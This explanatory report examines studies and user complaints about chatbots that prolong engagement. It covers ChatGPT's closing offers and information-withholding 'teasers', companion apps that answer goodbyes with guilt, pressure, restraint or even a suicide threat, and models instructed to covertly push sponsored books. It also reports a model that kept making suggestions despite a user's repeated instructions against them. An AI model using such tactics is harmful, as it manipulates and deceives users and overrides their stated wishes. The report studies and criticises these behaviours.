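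Comparing single turns avoids the length problem. Users revealed personal data in 26% of turns where ChatGPT used human-like language and in 20% of turns where it didn't. Roles could account for some of this modest difference. Companion turns contained more human-like language and more personal data. Users revealed personal data in over 35% of them, compared with 18% to 20% of turns in the other two roles. For example, someone describing a divorce will mention personal details and will probably get a sympathetic answer, whichever comes first.

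Karnam and colleagues acknowledge that they found a correlation between accepted offers and longer conversations, but they also suggest that successful steering "fosters deeper and more extended interactions". Accepting an offer adds a turn, because the user has to write a reply to accept it. Longer conversations also give users more chances to accept an offer. These chances alone could produce a large difference in length. If half of conversations had two turns and half had six, all fixed in advance, and each reply had an 18.3% chance of being an acceptance, conversations with at least one acceptance would average 5.1 turns and the others 3.2, even though steering had no effect on length.

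Offers may well lengthen conversations. A user who would have stopped after the explanation of mortgages might stay to see the monthly payments, then ask about a cheaper loan. But the donated histories can't show how often this happens, because there is no baseline to compare them with.

### Habits that form early

The rise after GPT-4o may have come from the system or from its users, depending partly on how easily people change the way they use a chatbot. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied this in 139,535 WildChat conversations by 7,955 users, dating from April 2023 to May 2024. They used only the first prompt of each conversation and separated the task from the wording around it. In "Please write a template email for school", the wording is "Please" and everything else is the task.

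They then turned each piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for similar texts, and counted a new type whenever a user's text was far enough from everything that person had written before. For the 2,032 users with at least ten conversations over at least 15 days, two simple curves fit the results almost perfectly, with i as the number of conversations so far:

types of task ≈ 0.645 × i + 0.898

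types of wording ≈ 1.004 × ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450

After 20 conversations the average user has tried about 14 types of task but only three or four types of wording. Users do most of their experimenting with wording in the first three to five conversations. They settle on different wording from one another, so they are apparently not all discovering one best way to write a prompt.

What people write early also predicts what they write later. Users who wrote "please" in any of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues think early use itself strengthens the habit, and they fit a statistical model with a separate baseline for each user because some people are simply more polite. But whether someone wrote "please" early on is also fixed for each user, so the model can't really separate a habit formed in the first five conversations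 from politeness the user already had. Zhu and colleagues accept that their data cannot support causal claims.

Users write their first prompt before the system has offered anything, so this evidence doesn't measure how they respond to suggestions. It does make it less likely that hundreds of people suddenly changed their behavior in the middle of 2024. The donated histories also hint that users changed little. In Karnam and colleagues' data, the users' own human-like language, such as addressing ChatGPT as "you" or writing "please", stayed at 20% to 30% of turns throughout, while ChatGPT's doubled. This fits the explanation that ChatGPT made more attempts and users were about as willing as before to follow them, although writing style doesn't directly measure that willingness.

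But habits can change when people try a new model. Zhu and colleagues found 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4 when the service added it. Their last few prompts to GPT-3.5 were nearly identical in wording, but their first prompts to GPT-4 differed from these about as much as a beginner's prompts differ from one another. If a new model makes people experiment again, the donors might have been open to new habits, including taking up offers, when they got GPT-4o. But those 246 people had chosen to try GPT-4, perhaps because they wanted to experiment. ChatGPT users often get a new model without asking for it and, as Karnam and colleagues point out, may not notice.

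People's wording in the WildChat data also varied with their purpose, and differed most from their usual wording when they wanted social or emotional support. So people may approach companion conversations differently even before ChatGPT suggests anything, and a high rate of following suggestions in those conversations could partly reflect what they came for.

Comparing each donor's acceptance rate before and after May 2024, within the same role, would show whether the same people became more willing to accept suggestions. This would be a more direct test than either study has made, and the donated histories would allow it because many donors must have conversations from both periods.

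## ChatGPT's closing offers and the complaints about them

The donated histories end in October 2025. By then, users were following a suggestion in almost half of their conversations. The way ChatGPT ended its answers changed markedly over the next year, and users complained about both the old endings and the new ones.

### From questions to teasers

In 2025 ChatGPT often ended its answers with a plain question. PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* (2026) describes one that began "Would you like to know more about how Tailscale could work", after an answer about networking software. By November 2025 a daily user had complained on OpenAI's forum in *Feedback on Forced Follow-Up Prompts in ChatGPT*. The user guessed that the questions were meant to keep people engaged and to help beginners who didn't know how to reply, but found them contrived and wanted a way to turn them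 off.

The PCWorld writer returned to ChatGPT in March 2026 after months away and was relieved that the questions had stopped. But on 7 March, four days before the PCWorld article appeared, Reddit users started sharing a new kind of ending. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* reproduces several. An answer about the wolf cut, a hairstyle, ended with "There's one very specific mistake stylists make with wolf cuts". Another promised "a foolproof method that all the fashion photographers use".

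According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), on 16 March the company began rolling out an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that "reduces teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". The entry includes no figures for how common the teasers had been or how much the update reduced them.

Teasers open a curiosity gap by mentioning information that seems to matter to the user without revealing it. The offer "Would you like me to work out the monthly payments?" describes what the user will get, so a user who doesn't need the payments can ignore it. Suppose the answer ended instead with "There's one mistake borrowers make with fixed rates that can cost them thousands." The user can't tell whether the mistake is relevant without asking. Asking takes only two words, but the answer should already have explained the mistake if it was relevant.

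A system could raise its acceptance rate by moving useful information out of one answer and into the next, because "What mistake?" is an entailed turn, just like "Yes, it's 200,000 over 25 years". This is a problem for anyone who uses the acceptance rate to measure helpfulness. MediaCat reports that some users also claimed the promised information never came or didn't exist. A teaser for information that doesn't exist gives the user a false belief, which makes it much closer to manipulation than an ordinary offer is.

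When GPT-5.5 Instant became the default model on 5 May 2026, OpenAI said that it "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions", which could refer to clarifying questions as well as closing offers. The later notes, which run to 30 October and cover the release of GPT-6, mention no further change to closing offers.

Since 9 October, some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, have seen a prediction of their own next message in the box where they type. They can press Tab to accept it and edit it before sending. The feature is on by default, but users can turn it off in settings. If OpenAI added it to ordinary chats, steering would be harder to study, because an accepted prediction would look like the user's own idea in the chat history. An annotator would label the turn neutral if the previous answer contained no offer.

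### Training or the system prompt

One explanation for the teasers is that OpenAI's training rewarded them. Developers train chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or software score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends even partly on whether users reply, endings that prompt replies will become more common, whether or not anyone at the company wanted them.

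MediaCat suggests that something like this may have happened during testing, and also points to a commercial motive. OpenAI wasn't profitable, and more frequent use would make ChatGPT more attractive to advertisers. Yet 80% of users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, according to OpenAI data cited by analyst Benedict Evans. OpenAI started testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February, a month before the Reddit discussion. But a motive doesn't explain how the teasers got into the answers, and OpenAI did not respond to MediaCat's request for comment.

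In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI admitted that an earlier update had made ChatGPT too agreeable. It withdrew the update, changed how it used feedback, and said it was working on measuring long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment. So training on users' immediate reactions could plausibly produce habits that the developer later regrets.

The other explanation is the system prompt, hidden text that the developer places before each conversation to tell the model how to behave. Adding an instruction to point users to something else of interest could change millions of answers overnight without retraining. OpenAI does adjust ChatGPT's manner this way. In January 2026 it announced a "Personality System Prompt Update" to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

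Either route could have started with a reasonable aim. On 3 March, four days before the Reddit discussion, OpenAI promised fewer "unnecessary dead ends" in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026). That may have meant fewer needless refusals, but trying to stop conversations from ending abruptly could also have produced more hooks.

A forum post from March 2026, *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, describes the best available test. Its writer asked several GPT-5 models "How can I rake my yard?" without a system prompt. The question had often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website, but none of the 450 answers contained one. The writer then gave eight models from three companies a random selection of questions from Alpaca Eval, a standard set of test requests. Another language model sorted the 864 answers. It flagged three as teasers, but the writer read those three and reclassified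 them, leaving none. Plain offers of extra help were common, though:

| Model | Developer | Answers | Share with a plain offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 95 | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Google | 135 | 6.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 67 | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 42 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 33 | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | OpenAI | 126 | 19.0% |
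| GPT-5.4 nano | OpenAI | 165 | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenAI | 201 | 70.6% |

The absence of teasers in 450 answers to the raking question is unlikely to be luck. If 1% of answers contained a teaser, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^450, or about 1%. But 450 answers to one question are weak evidence about other questions, and only 492 of the answers in the wider test came from OpenAI's models.

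The test's main weakness is that the writer didn't put ChatGPT's system prompt back to see whether the teasers returned. The test therefore shows that something about the website mattered, but the system prompt is only one possible cause. ChatGPT may also draw on a user's past chats and saved preferences, and the models OpenAI offers to programmers may differ from those on its website.

The writer also argues from timing. The raking question still produced teasers on the website on 16 March but not on 17 March, and Twitter posts suggested that several models had started and stopped producing them together. One shared instruction would explain this more easily than retraining each model. However, the writer calls the Twitter evidence speculative, and OpenAI's note names only GPT-5.3 Instant. A company can also replace a model with a retrained version in a day, so the sudden end of the teasers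 doesn't by itself rule out retraining.

Both explanations could be partly right. The writer concedes that training may have given the models a tendency that a new instruction then brought out. OpenAI could test this by running several models with the system prompts from before and after 16 March. If every model produced teasers with the old prompt and none with the new one, the prompt would be the main cause. If only some models showed this pattern, their training must have contributed.

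In the forum test, GPT-5.4 mini made plain offers in 71% of its answers with no system prompt, so it must have learned the habit in training. Ordinary closing offers would therefore continue without a system prompt, though the teasers probably depended on one. The habit doesn't mean that OpenAI rewarded engagement, because the people who score answers may think that an offer of more help makes an answer better.

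### What OpenAI says it wants

In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI wrote that its goal "isn't to hold your attention". It said it cared less about clicks and time spent than about whether people did what they came to do, and that less time in ChatGPT was often a sign that it had worked. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

The teasers clearly conflict with this aim, because they keep a user from leaving with a complete answer. Plain offers are harder to judge. OpenAI's examples of good use include explaining someone's lab results and helping them work out what to ask their doctor. A patient may not know they need such questions until ChatGPT offers to write them. Making the same offer after every answer would help fewer people.

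OpenAI also tracks whether users come back daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. But people also return out of habit, and return visits alone can't distinguish habit from usefulness. A company could ignore session length and still end up favouring conversation endings that give people a reason to come back.

Acceptance rates would help to show whether closing offers serve users, especially alongside a baseline from answers without an offer. OpenAI gives none in its release notes, and no other developer appears to have published any. OpenAI did publish a similar figure in September 2026, when it made a more permissive setting the default for new connections to health data. To explain the change, it said that more than 70% of the feature's users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use their data without asking each time. OpenAI could use its own records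 to calculate separate acceptance rates for teasers and plain offers.

### How users push back

The easiest response is to ignore the offer. The people who donated their chat histories ignored or refused more than half of ChatGPT's suggestions, but this doesn't prevent ChatGPT from making another in its next answer.

Users who want the offers to stop can write custom instructions, which ChatGPT receives with every conversation. MediaCat reports that users posted several guides to wording such a request within two days of the first Reddit complaint about teasers. Nobody seems to have measured how well these requests worked. OpenAI said in November 2025 that its GPT-5.1 models followed custom instructions more reliably, and in July 2026 it raised the limit for paying users from 1,500 characters to 5,000. The separate style controls it added in December 2025 cover warmth, enthusiasm, emojis,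 and headers and lists, but not closing offers.

At least one user found that custom instructions didn't stop the offers. In *Serious Report*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a high-school teacher complained that GPT-5.6 ended a large share of its answers with two or three suggested next steps. The teacher had rewritten the instructions several times, more explicitly each time, to forbid suggestions unless asked for. The model kept making them, even at the end of an answer about how to stop them. The teacher already had a way of planning lessons, and the suggestions often pulled the conversation away from it.

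Other forum members suggested checking the personalisation settings, starting a new conversation, or making sure that ChatGPT hadn't switched to GPT-5.5 without notice. The teacher had already adjusted the settings, and had seen the same behaviour in new conversations and with both models. Another user reported the same problem with GPT-5.5. These reports seem to conflict with OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions, though a model could ask fewer questions while suggesting more next steps. Two people's experience can't show how common the problem is.

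The teacher also reported that options to "explore further" appeared beneath summaries of what ChatGPT had stored in its memory. If the app adds some suggestions separately from the model's answer, instructing the model not to make suggestions may not remove them. That would explain only part of the failure, because the model could have left out the suggestions inside its answers.

The teacher compared the suggestions to intrusive software and to a computer virus. This looks a lot like reactance, because the teacher had repeatedly declined the offers in advance and they continued anyway. If that caused the anger, softer wording wouldn't help much. The teacher asked for a switch to turn the suggestions off completely, much as the user in 2025 had.

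Mass complaints may have worked better. OpenAI announced its update nine days after the Reddit discussion began, and earlier that month it had presented GPT-5.3 Instant as a response to user feedback. OpenAI didn't say that complaints prompted the change to teasers, but the timing makes this likely. The teasers were also unusually easy to complain about, because a screenshot of one is funny and needs no explanation.

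### Who notices

Forum complaints come only from people who noticed something, so we can learn little from them about other users. For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 regular users of language models, aged 18 to 29, about "dark patterns". The term originally meant interface designs that trick or pressure people, such as a hidden opt-out. The researchers extend it to manipulative or deceptive ways of talking, whether or not the developer intended them.

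Each participant read eleven short scenarios, each with two possible answers, one with a dark pattern and one without. The interviewer asked whether anything in either answer felt manipulative, then which answer the participant preferred and how they might protect themselves. One of the eleven patterns, "interaction padding", covers both overlong answers and excessive follow-up questions. Its scenario tested only overlong answers, with a long explanation of a simple programming error.

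Of the 34 participants, 19 recognised the padding as manipulative, while 31 recognised unrequested product recommendations as manipulative. Those who noticed the padding mostly felt it wasted their time. Others took the length for thoroughness, or saw that the response answered the question and paid little attention to the rest. Real users would probably notice the padding less often, since they don't have a shorter answer beside the long one or an interviewer asking about manipulation.

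The study's materials also show how ordinary closing offers have become. In the product recommendation scenario, the user asks which colour of light helps with sleep, and the answer without the dark pattern ends by offering to help set up the user's lights. In another scenario, about a person who has stopped taking medication, the answer without the dark pattern offers to look up trusted resources. Shi and colleagues wrote these answers as neutral comparisons, so their results can't show whether people find a plain closing offer manipulative.

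Recognising manipulation didn't always make people reject it. Participants preferred the manipulative answer in 57 of the 310 cases (18.4%) where they had recognised the manipulation. The 310 cases seem to include those where people recognised it only after the interviewer had explained it. For flattery, 25 people are counted as recognising it, although only 17 had spotted it unaided. Eight of the 25 still preferred the flattering answer. Some participants enjoyed the praise or found a manipulative answer more convenient, and saw no reason to avoid it.

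Some of those who objected said they would check the facts elsewhere or tell the model to leave out advertising and flattery. Others thought users could do little except stop using the system. Shi and colleagues did not test whether any of these plans would work. The teacher had already tried telling the model to stop, but that had failed.

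## Companion apps that try to keep users from leaving

When ChatGPT ends an answer with an offer, it is unclear whether the user has finished. Users of companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, often say goodbye, so researchers know they intended to leave. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), between 11% and 20% of users said goodbye, depending on the dataset, and on some apps more than half did after longer conversations. Companion conversations had the highest entailed share in the donated ChatGPT histories, but those histories had no baseline.

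*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an audit of how companion apps reply when users say goodbye, and experiments on how people respond to those replies. De Freitas did the research in 2025 with Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan Uğuralp.

### Four exchanges and a goodbye

The audit covered six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user. It opened with a question or a casual remark, kept the conversation going for four exchanges, and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers saved the companion's reply to the goodbye and started again with a new account or conversation, until they had 200 replies from each app.

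Two of the researchers then read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six categories, which they had developed from the same material. Their classifications agreed almost perfectly.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 19.8% |
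| Fear of missing out | The companion mentions a selfie and asks if the user wants to see it | 15.5% |
| Restraint | The companion grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on with the previous topic | 3.2% |

The shares add up to 107% because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of goodbyes and Talkie to 57%. The rates were lower for Replika (31%), Character.ai (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%), and Flourish produced no manipulative replies. The overall figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the figure to 31.2%. Both averages weight every app equally, regardless of how many people use it. PolyBuzz and Talkie account for 62% of the manipulative replies.

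Flourish is a mental health and wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and the researchers had predicted that it would not manipulate users. None of its 200 replies was manipulative, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, but one app is not enough to show that the other companies' need for revenue explains their replies. Chai carries advertisements and sells premium features, yet its rate of manipulative replies was less than half that of Replika, which had no advertisements.

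The choice of character may also affect the rates for PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, where the researchers chose at random from the popular characters on the screen. A character written as a jealous boyfriend would probably try to keep the user from leaving regardless of what the app's developer wanted, and grabbing someone's arm may be part of the story.

Friends also say some of these things. "You're leaving already?" is an ordinary remark at the end of an evening, and it belongs to the most common category, premature exit. Even without that category, at least 246 of the 1,000 replies from the other five apps used another tactic, so a stricter definition would still give a rate of about 25%. A broader definition would give a higher rate. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in AI, instructs a model to look for cliffhangers and guilt about the user's absence, but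 also for open invitations such as "Come back anytime", which many people would consider a polite goodbye.

### Longer conversations after the goodbye

To find out whether such replies keep people talking, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Participants then saw a notice that their required time was over, with instructions to send one of three goodbyes. Jessie answered with a randomly assigned reply, either a control ("Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day") or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. The experiment did not test the tactic of ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. They received a small bonus for any extra time but didn't know about it beforehand.

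These are the averages for what participants did after Jessie's reply:

| Jessie's reply | Seconds | Messages | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 15.9 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Fear of missing out | 97.8 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Restraint | 63.3 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond | 55.1 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit | 43.1 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 41.7 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five manipulative replies significantly increased all three measures. The 14-fold increase that the Harvard Gazette mentions is in the number of messages people sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply. It is so large partly because people in the control group sent hardly any. In absolute terms, the fear-of-missing-out reply added about 3.4 messages and 82 seconds.

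The reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." Like ChatGPT's teasers, it opens a curiosity gap.

The comparison with the control group may exaggerate the effect of manipulation. "Goodbye and take care" ends the conversation, while each of the five other replies gives the user something to answer. A friendly question such as "Are you doing anything nice tonight?" might also have kept people for a minute, but the experiment didn't test one. The experiment shows that the manipulative replies delayed people compared with a clean goodbye, but not how much of the delay came from guilt, pressure or temptation.

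### Replying and staying willingly

The three measures include everything participants wrote, regardless of content, so someone who answered "You can't stop me" scored as more engaged than someone who left without replying. Under the labels Karnam and colleagues used for ChatGPT, "You can't stop me" would be a contradicted turn and "Sure what is it?" would be an entailed one.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations, 50 for each manipulative reply, in which the participant had written at least one more message. Of these participants, 75.4% repeated that they wanted to leave. The researchers classed 42.8% as polite, 30.5% as curious and 14.8% as negative, and one person could belong to several groups.

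Users reacted very differently to each tactic. Everyone who answered the fear-of-missing-out reply was curious, and 4.1% reacted negatively. After emotional neglect, 2.1% were curious, 54.2% were polite and 20.8% pushed back. One participant told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Restraint provoked negative reactions most often, at 32.6%, including "Are you threatening me?" Still, 43.5% of people responded to it politely, and one offered to talk again after eight that evening.

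So the restraint reply came second for time spent and messages sent partly because people objected to it. A company that looked only at these totals could mistake the objections for success.

The 75.4% is not the share of people who refused to stay, because someone could ask what Jessie wanted to say, chat for several minutes and then say goodbye again. Calculating an acceptance rate for each tactic would require knowing how many participants wrote back and how many of those took up what Jessie proposed. The published averages include neither number, so they can't be converted into excess uptake.

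### Curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment

After the conversation, participants rated how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply to their goodbye. Three questions each covered curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment, on scales of 100 points. The researchers then used mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect passes through something else, such as a feeling. For curiosity the calculation is

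effect through curiosity = rise in curiosity × extra engagement per point of curiosity

Curiosity partly explained how the fear-of-missing-out reply affected the time people stayed and the number of messages and words they wrote. Anger partly explained the number of messages and words after every manipulative reply, but not how long people stayed, perhaps because angry people wrote a quick protest and left. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects.

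The researchers interpret the anger as reactance. If they are right, the result is unusual, because people who resented the pressure to stay wrote more to the chatbot, at least briefly. However, they asked participants only whether they felt angry, aggravated or mad, not whether they felt that Jessie was threatening their freedom to leave. Some may simply have been annoyed by a silly message.

Another experiment, with a nationally representative sample of 1,160 Americans, compared the control reply with one that appealed to fear of missing out, after either five or 15 minutes of conversation. The length of the conversation made no detectable difference to how much people wrote or how long they stayed. The fear-of-missing-out reply raised average curiosity from about 50 to 68 after the short conversation and from 52 to 68 after the long one. Average enjoyment was around 57 in every group.

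This is good evidence that the reply made people curious without making the conversation more attractive. The people who stayed weren't necessarily having a bad time, since their enjoyment was slightly above the middle of the scale.

Measured curiosity accounts for only a small part of the extra time, though. In the long conversations, the reply raised curiosity by 15.25 points, and the published results imply about 0.407 extra seconds per point:

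15.25 × 0.407 = 6.2 seconds

If the reply added about 82 seconds, as it had in the earlier experiment, curiosity explains less than a tenth of that time. Its true contribution is probably larger, because a few ratings given after the conversation only roughly measure what someone felt at the time. People who were curious also tended to enjoy themselves, which makes the two effects hard to separate. And because only the replies were assigned at random, not how curious people felt, the link could partly run the other way: someone who stayed and had a good chat might have remembered being more curious than they were.

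Politeness may also be part of the explanation. It was the most common attitude in the conversations the researchers read, but their questionnaire didn't cover it. The closest questions were those on guilt, including one about whether participants had felt like apologising for trying to leave. But a person can reply to the app out of good manners without feeling guilty, much as people say a second goodbye on the phone.

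De Freitas says that the pull of curiosity weakens when people perceive an intention to manipulate them. Recognising the trick is therefore a defence, but it may be hard to recognise in time. In a podcast by Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas says that people are not very good at detecting manipulation through fear of missing out. Karpas also reports that most American bills on chatbot safety rely on disclosure, such as regular reminders that the user is talking to a chatbot. Such reminders might not help much here, because the participants already knew that Jessie was an AI companion and many still wanted to hear the one more thing.

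### Costs to the company

After the experiment with Jessie, a participant posted a screenshot of the chatbot's goodbye on a Reddit forum about the platform that had recruited them. Others called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive", and some compared it to a former partner. These reactions led the researchers to test whether manipulative replies could harm the companies that use them.

The researchers showed 1,137 people, again from a nationally representative American sample, a short exchange on a fictional companion app. The user said "I'm going to head off now", and the companion answered with either one of the five manipulative replies or "Okay. That's all for now". Participants then rated the reply and the company on scales from 0 to 100.

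People's average wish to stop using the app was 46 after the neutral reply, 74 after restraint, 70 after emotional neglect and 60 after pressure to respond. Premature exit (48) and fear of missing out (43) did not differ significantly from the neutral reply. People's readiness to criticise the app to others followed the same pattern, at 35 after the neutral reply, 67 after restraint and 36 after fear of missing out.

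Restraint and emotional neglect also made people more inclined to say the company deserved to be sued, although the average scores were only 37 and 31. Even the neutral reply scored 58 on a separate question about legal liability, so participants may partly have been expressing a general view of technology companies.

Participants rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral one, including the reply that used fear of missing out. This seems to conflict with the claim that people can't detect that tactic, but the questionnaire asked directly about manipulation, which makes a trick easier to spot, as in the interviews by Shi and colleagues. People can also recognise a mild trick and not mind it.

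Fear of missing out therefore looks like the best tactic for a company that wants longer conversations, because it kept people longest and didn't make them any more likely to want to quit. "I exist solely for you" looks like the worst, since it added only 26 seconds and made people much keener to leave for good. Yet it belongs to the second most common category in the audit, while fear of missing out appeared in only about 6% of the replies from the five manipulative apps. If the companies had chosen their tactics by carefully testing them on people like these, we would expect fear of missing out to be the more common of the two. Perhaps the apps' models learned to plead from romantic fiction or from how their characters were written, or perhaps pleading works better on regular users. The researchers don't know whether the replies came from training, from developers' instructions or from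 neither.

The ratings are about an imaginary app, and the participants had nothing to lose by quitting it. Some may also have seen the Reddit discussion, because the researchers recruited them through the same platform about three weeks after the experiment with Jessie.

### People who are attached to their companions

Participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes at most and said goodbye because they were instructed to in a notice. Many users of companion apps have a much stronger bond with their companions. Harvard Gazette cites an earlier study in which De Freitas found that about half of Replika's users had romantic relationships with theirs. The experiment that found no difference between five and 15 minutes therefore provides little evidence about people who have talked to the same companion every night for a year. It also tested only fear of missing out, which can work without a relationship.

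Attachment probably matters most when an app appeals to guilt. A claim to exist solely for you is absurd from a stranger, and several participants treated it as a joke, but it could be painful from a companion you love. IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered* describes a married Danish man who tried to end a relationship with an AI character and got pleas such as "Keep me anyway". He knew that a program had generated them, but part of him felt that someone he loved was begging him to stay.

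Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, found similar behaviour when they interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared extracts from their conversations, so the evidence doesn't depend only on their memories. Companions coaxed them into talking longer, claimed to need their care and begged for love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The study can't show how common this is, because it recruited some participants who had posted about their relationships online, and the interviewers asked for memorable moments. But it shows that some attached users encounter pleas at least as extreme as those in the audit.

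Other evidence suggests that such users can react strongly to a loss. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) describes a study by De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two chatbot updates. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic roleplay, and in August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which many users found colder than its predecessor. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Some people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. People who post on these forums are probably keener than most users, and the study didn't test how they respond when a companion asks them to stay. Still, someone who grieves when a companion's personality changes is likely to feel guiltier about leaving it than a participant would about leaving Jessie.

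Long-term users might also be harder to keep in a conversation. They may have heard "You're leaving already?" so often that they ignore it, or learned to close the app without saying goodbye. An attached user who stays another ten minutes may really want to keep talking, so a longer conversation would be even weaker evidence of manipulation than it was in the experiment.

The apps may also treat established users differently. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, studied how Replika, Character.AI and GPT-4.1 respond to vulnerable users over four weeks of repeated conversations. GPT-4.1 gradually asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions and more often set boundaries or referred them elsewhere. Exploratory comparisons also suggested that responses varied with the user's bond with the companion. The study didn't examine goodbyes, but its results suggest that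 a companion may respond differently to someone who has used it for a month than to a new account after four exchanges.

No independent team appears to have repeated the farewell audit. A more informative study would follow consenting existing users, randomly replace some of their companions' manipulative replies with plain goodbyes, and record whether people who said they were going to bed did so. It could also record whether they came back the next day and whether those who stayed were glad they had.

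## A shopping assistant told to promote certain books

Unlike someone saying goodbye to a companion app, a shopper often hasn't decided what they want, so we can't tell from the conversation alone whether an assistant changed their choice or just helped them make it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) solved this problem in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* by randomly choosing which books to promote. If one book in five is sponsored and nothing favours the sponsored books, shoppers will pick one about 20% of the time, so a higher figure means that the promotion worked.

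### Five ways to promote the same books

The researchers ran two experiments with 2,012 Americans who read eBooks at least one or two days in a typical week. Each person chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The titles came from Goodreads lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s and cost between $2.99 and $10.

About 400 people used an ordinary search page. The rest talked to an assistant that ran on one of five frontier models from early 2026: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235b. When a shopper asked for something, the assistant fetched the five closest matches and showed them in a row to swipe through. The software had randomly marked one of the five as sponsored.

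The study had five conditions. The last column gives the sponsored-choice rate, the share of shoppers who picked a book the system was set to promote.

| Condition | How the system promoted sponsored books | Sponsored-choice rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Put two at the top of each page of ten results | 22.4% |
| Chat placement | Put one first in the row, with the catalogue's own description | 26.8% |
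| Chat persuasion | Put one first, and the assistant wrote descriptions that pushed it | 61.2% |
| Persuasion with labels | The same, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Concealed persuasion | The assistant pushed the book while trying not to raise suspicion | 40.7% |

Chatting made little difference by itself. The chat placement rate was 4.4 points higher than the search rate, which could easily be chance. The large jump came when the assistant had instructions to persuade. Using chat placement as the baseline,

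excess uptake = (0.612 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) = 47%

The assistant's persuasion therefore led almost half of the shoppers who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored book to pick a sponsored one. The same calculation gives 39% for persuasion with labels and 19% for concealed persuasion. These are lower bounds if the persuasion also put some shoppers off sponsored books.

Lively writing is unlikely to explain even part of the difference between the persuasion conditions and chat placement, although the assistant wrote its own descriptions only in the persuasion conditions. An honest assistant would write its most enthusiastic description for the book that fitted best, and because sponsorship was random, that book would be sponsored only a fifth of the time.

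The timing of the experiments is a slightly bigger concern. The first three conditions ran in January 2026 and the other two in February, so whether a person saw labels was not randomly assigned. This probably matters little, because recruitment was the same and the gap was only two weeks.

The instructions also limit what the results show about real shops. The assistant was told to push hard, never to mention sponsorship, and not to worry about deceiving participants, who had consented to it. The models may have complied more readily because of that reassurance.

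Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models within any condition, and concluded that current frontier models as a class can persuade shoppers. That conclusion is well supported, since even GPT-5.2, the weakest model in the chat persuasion condition, had a rate of 48%. But the models may not be equally persuasive. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 68%, and with only about 80 people per model in each condition, even this 20-point gap wasn't significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

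### Running down the other books

To find out how the assistants persuaded people, two of the researchers listed eleven techniques, six that make a book more appealing and five that make it less so. Three newer models then labelled the descriptions in all 1,207 persuasion conversations. A technique counted as present only if all three agreed.

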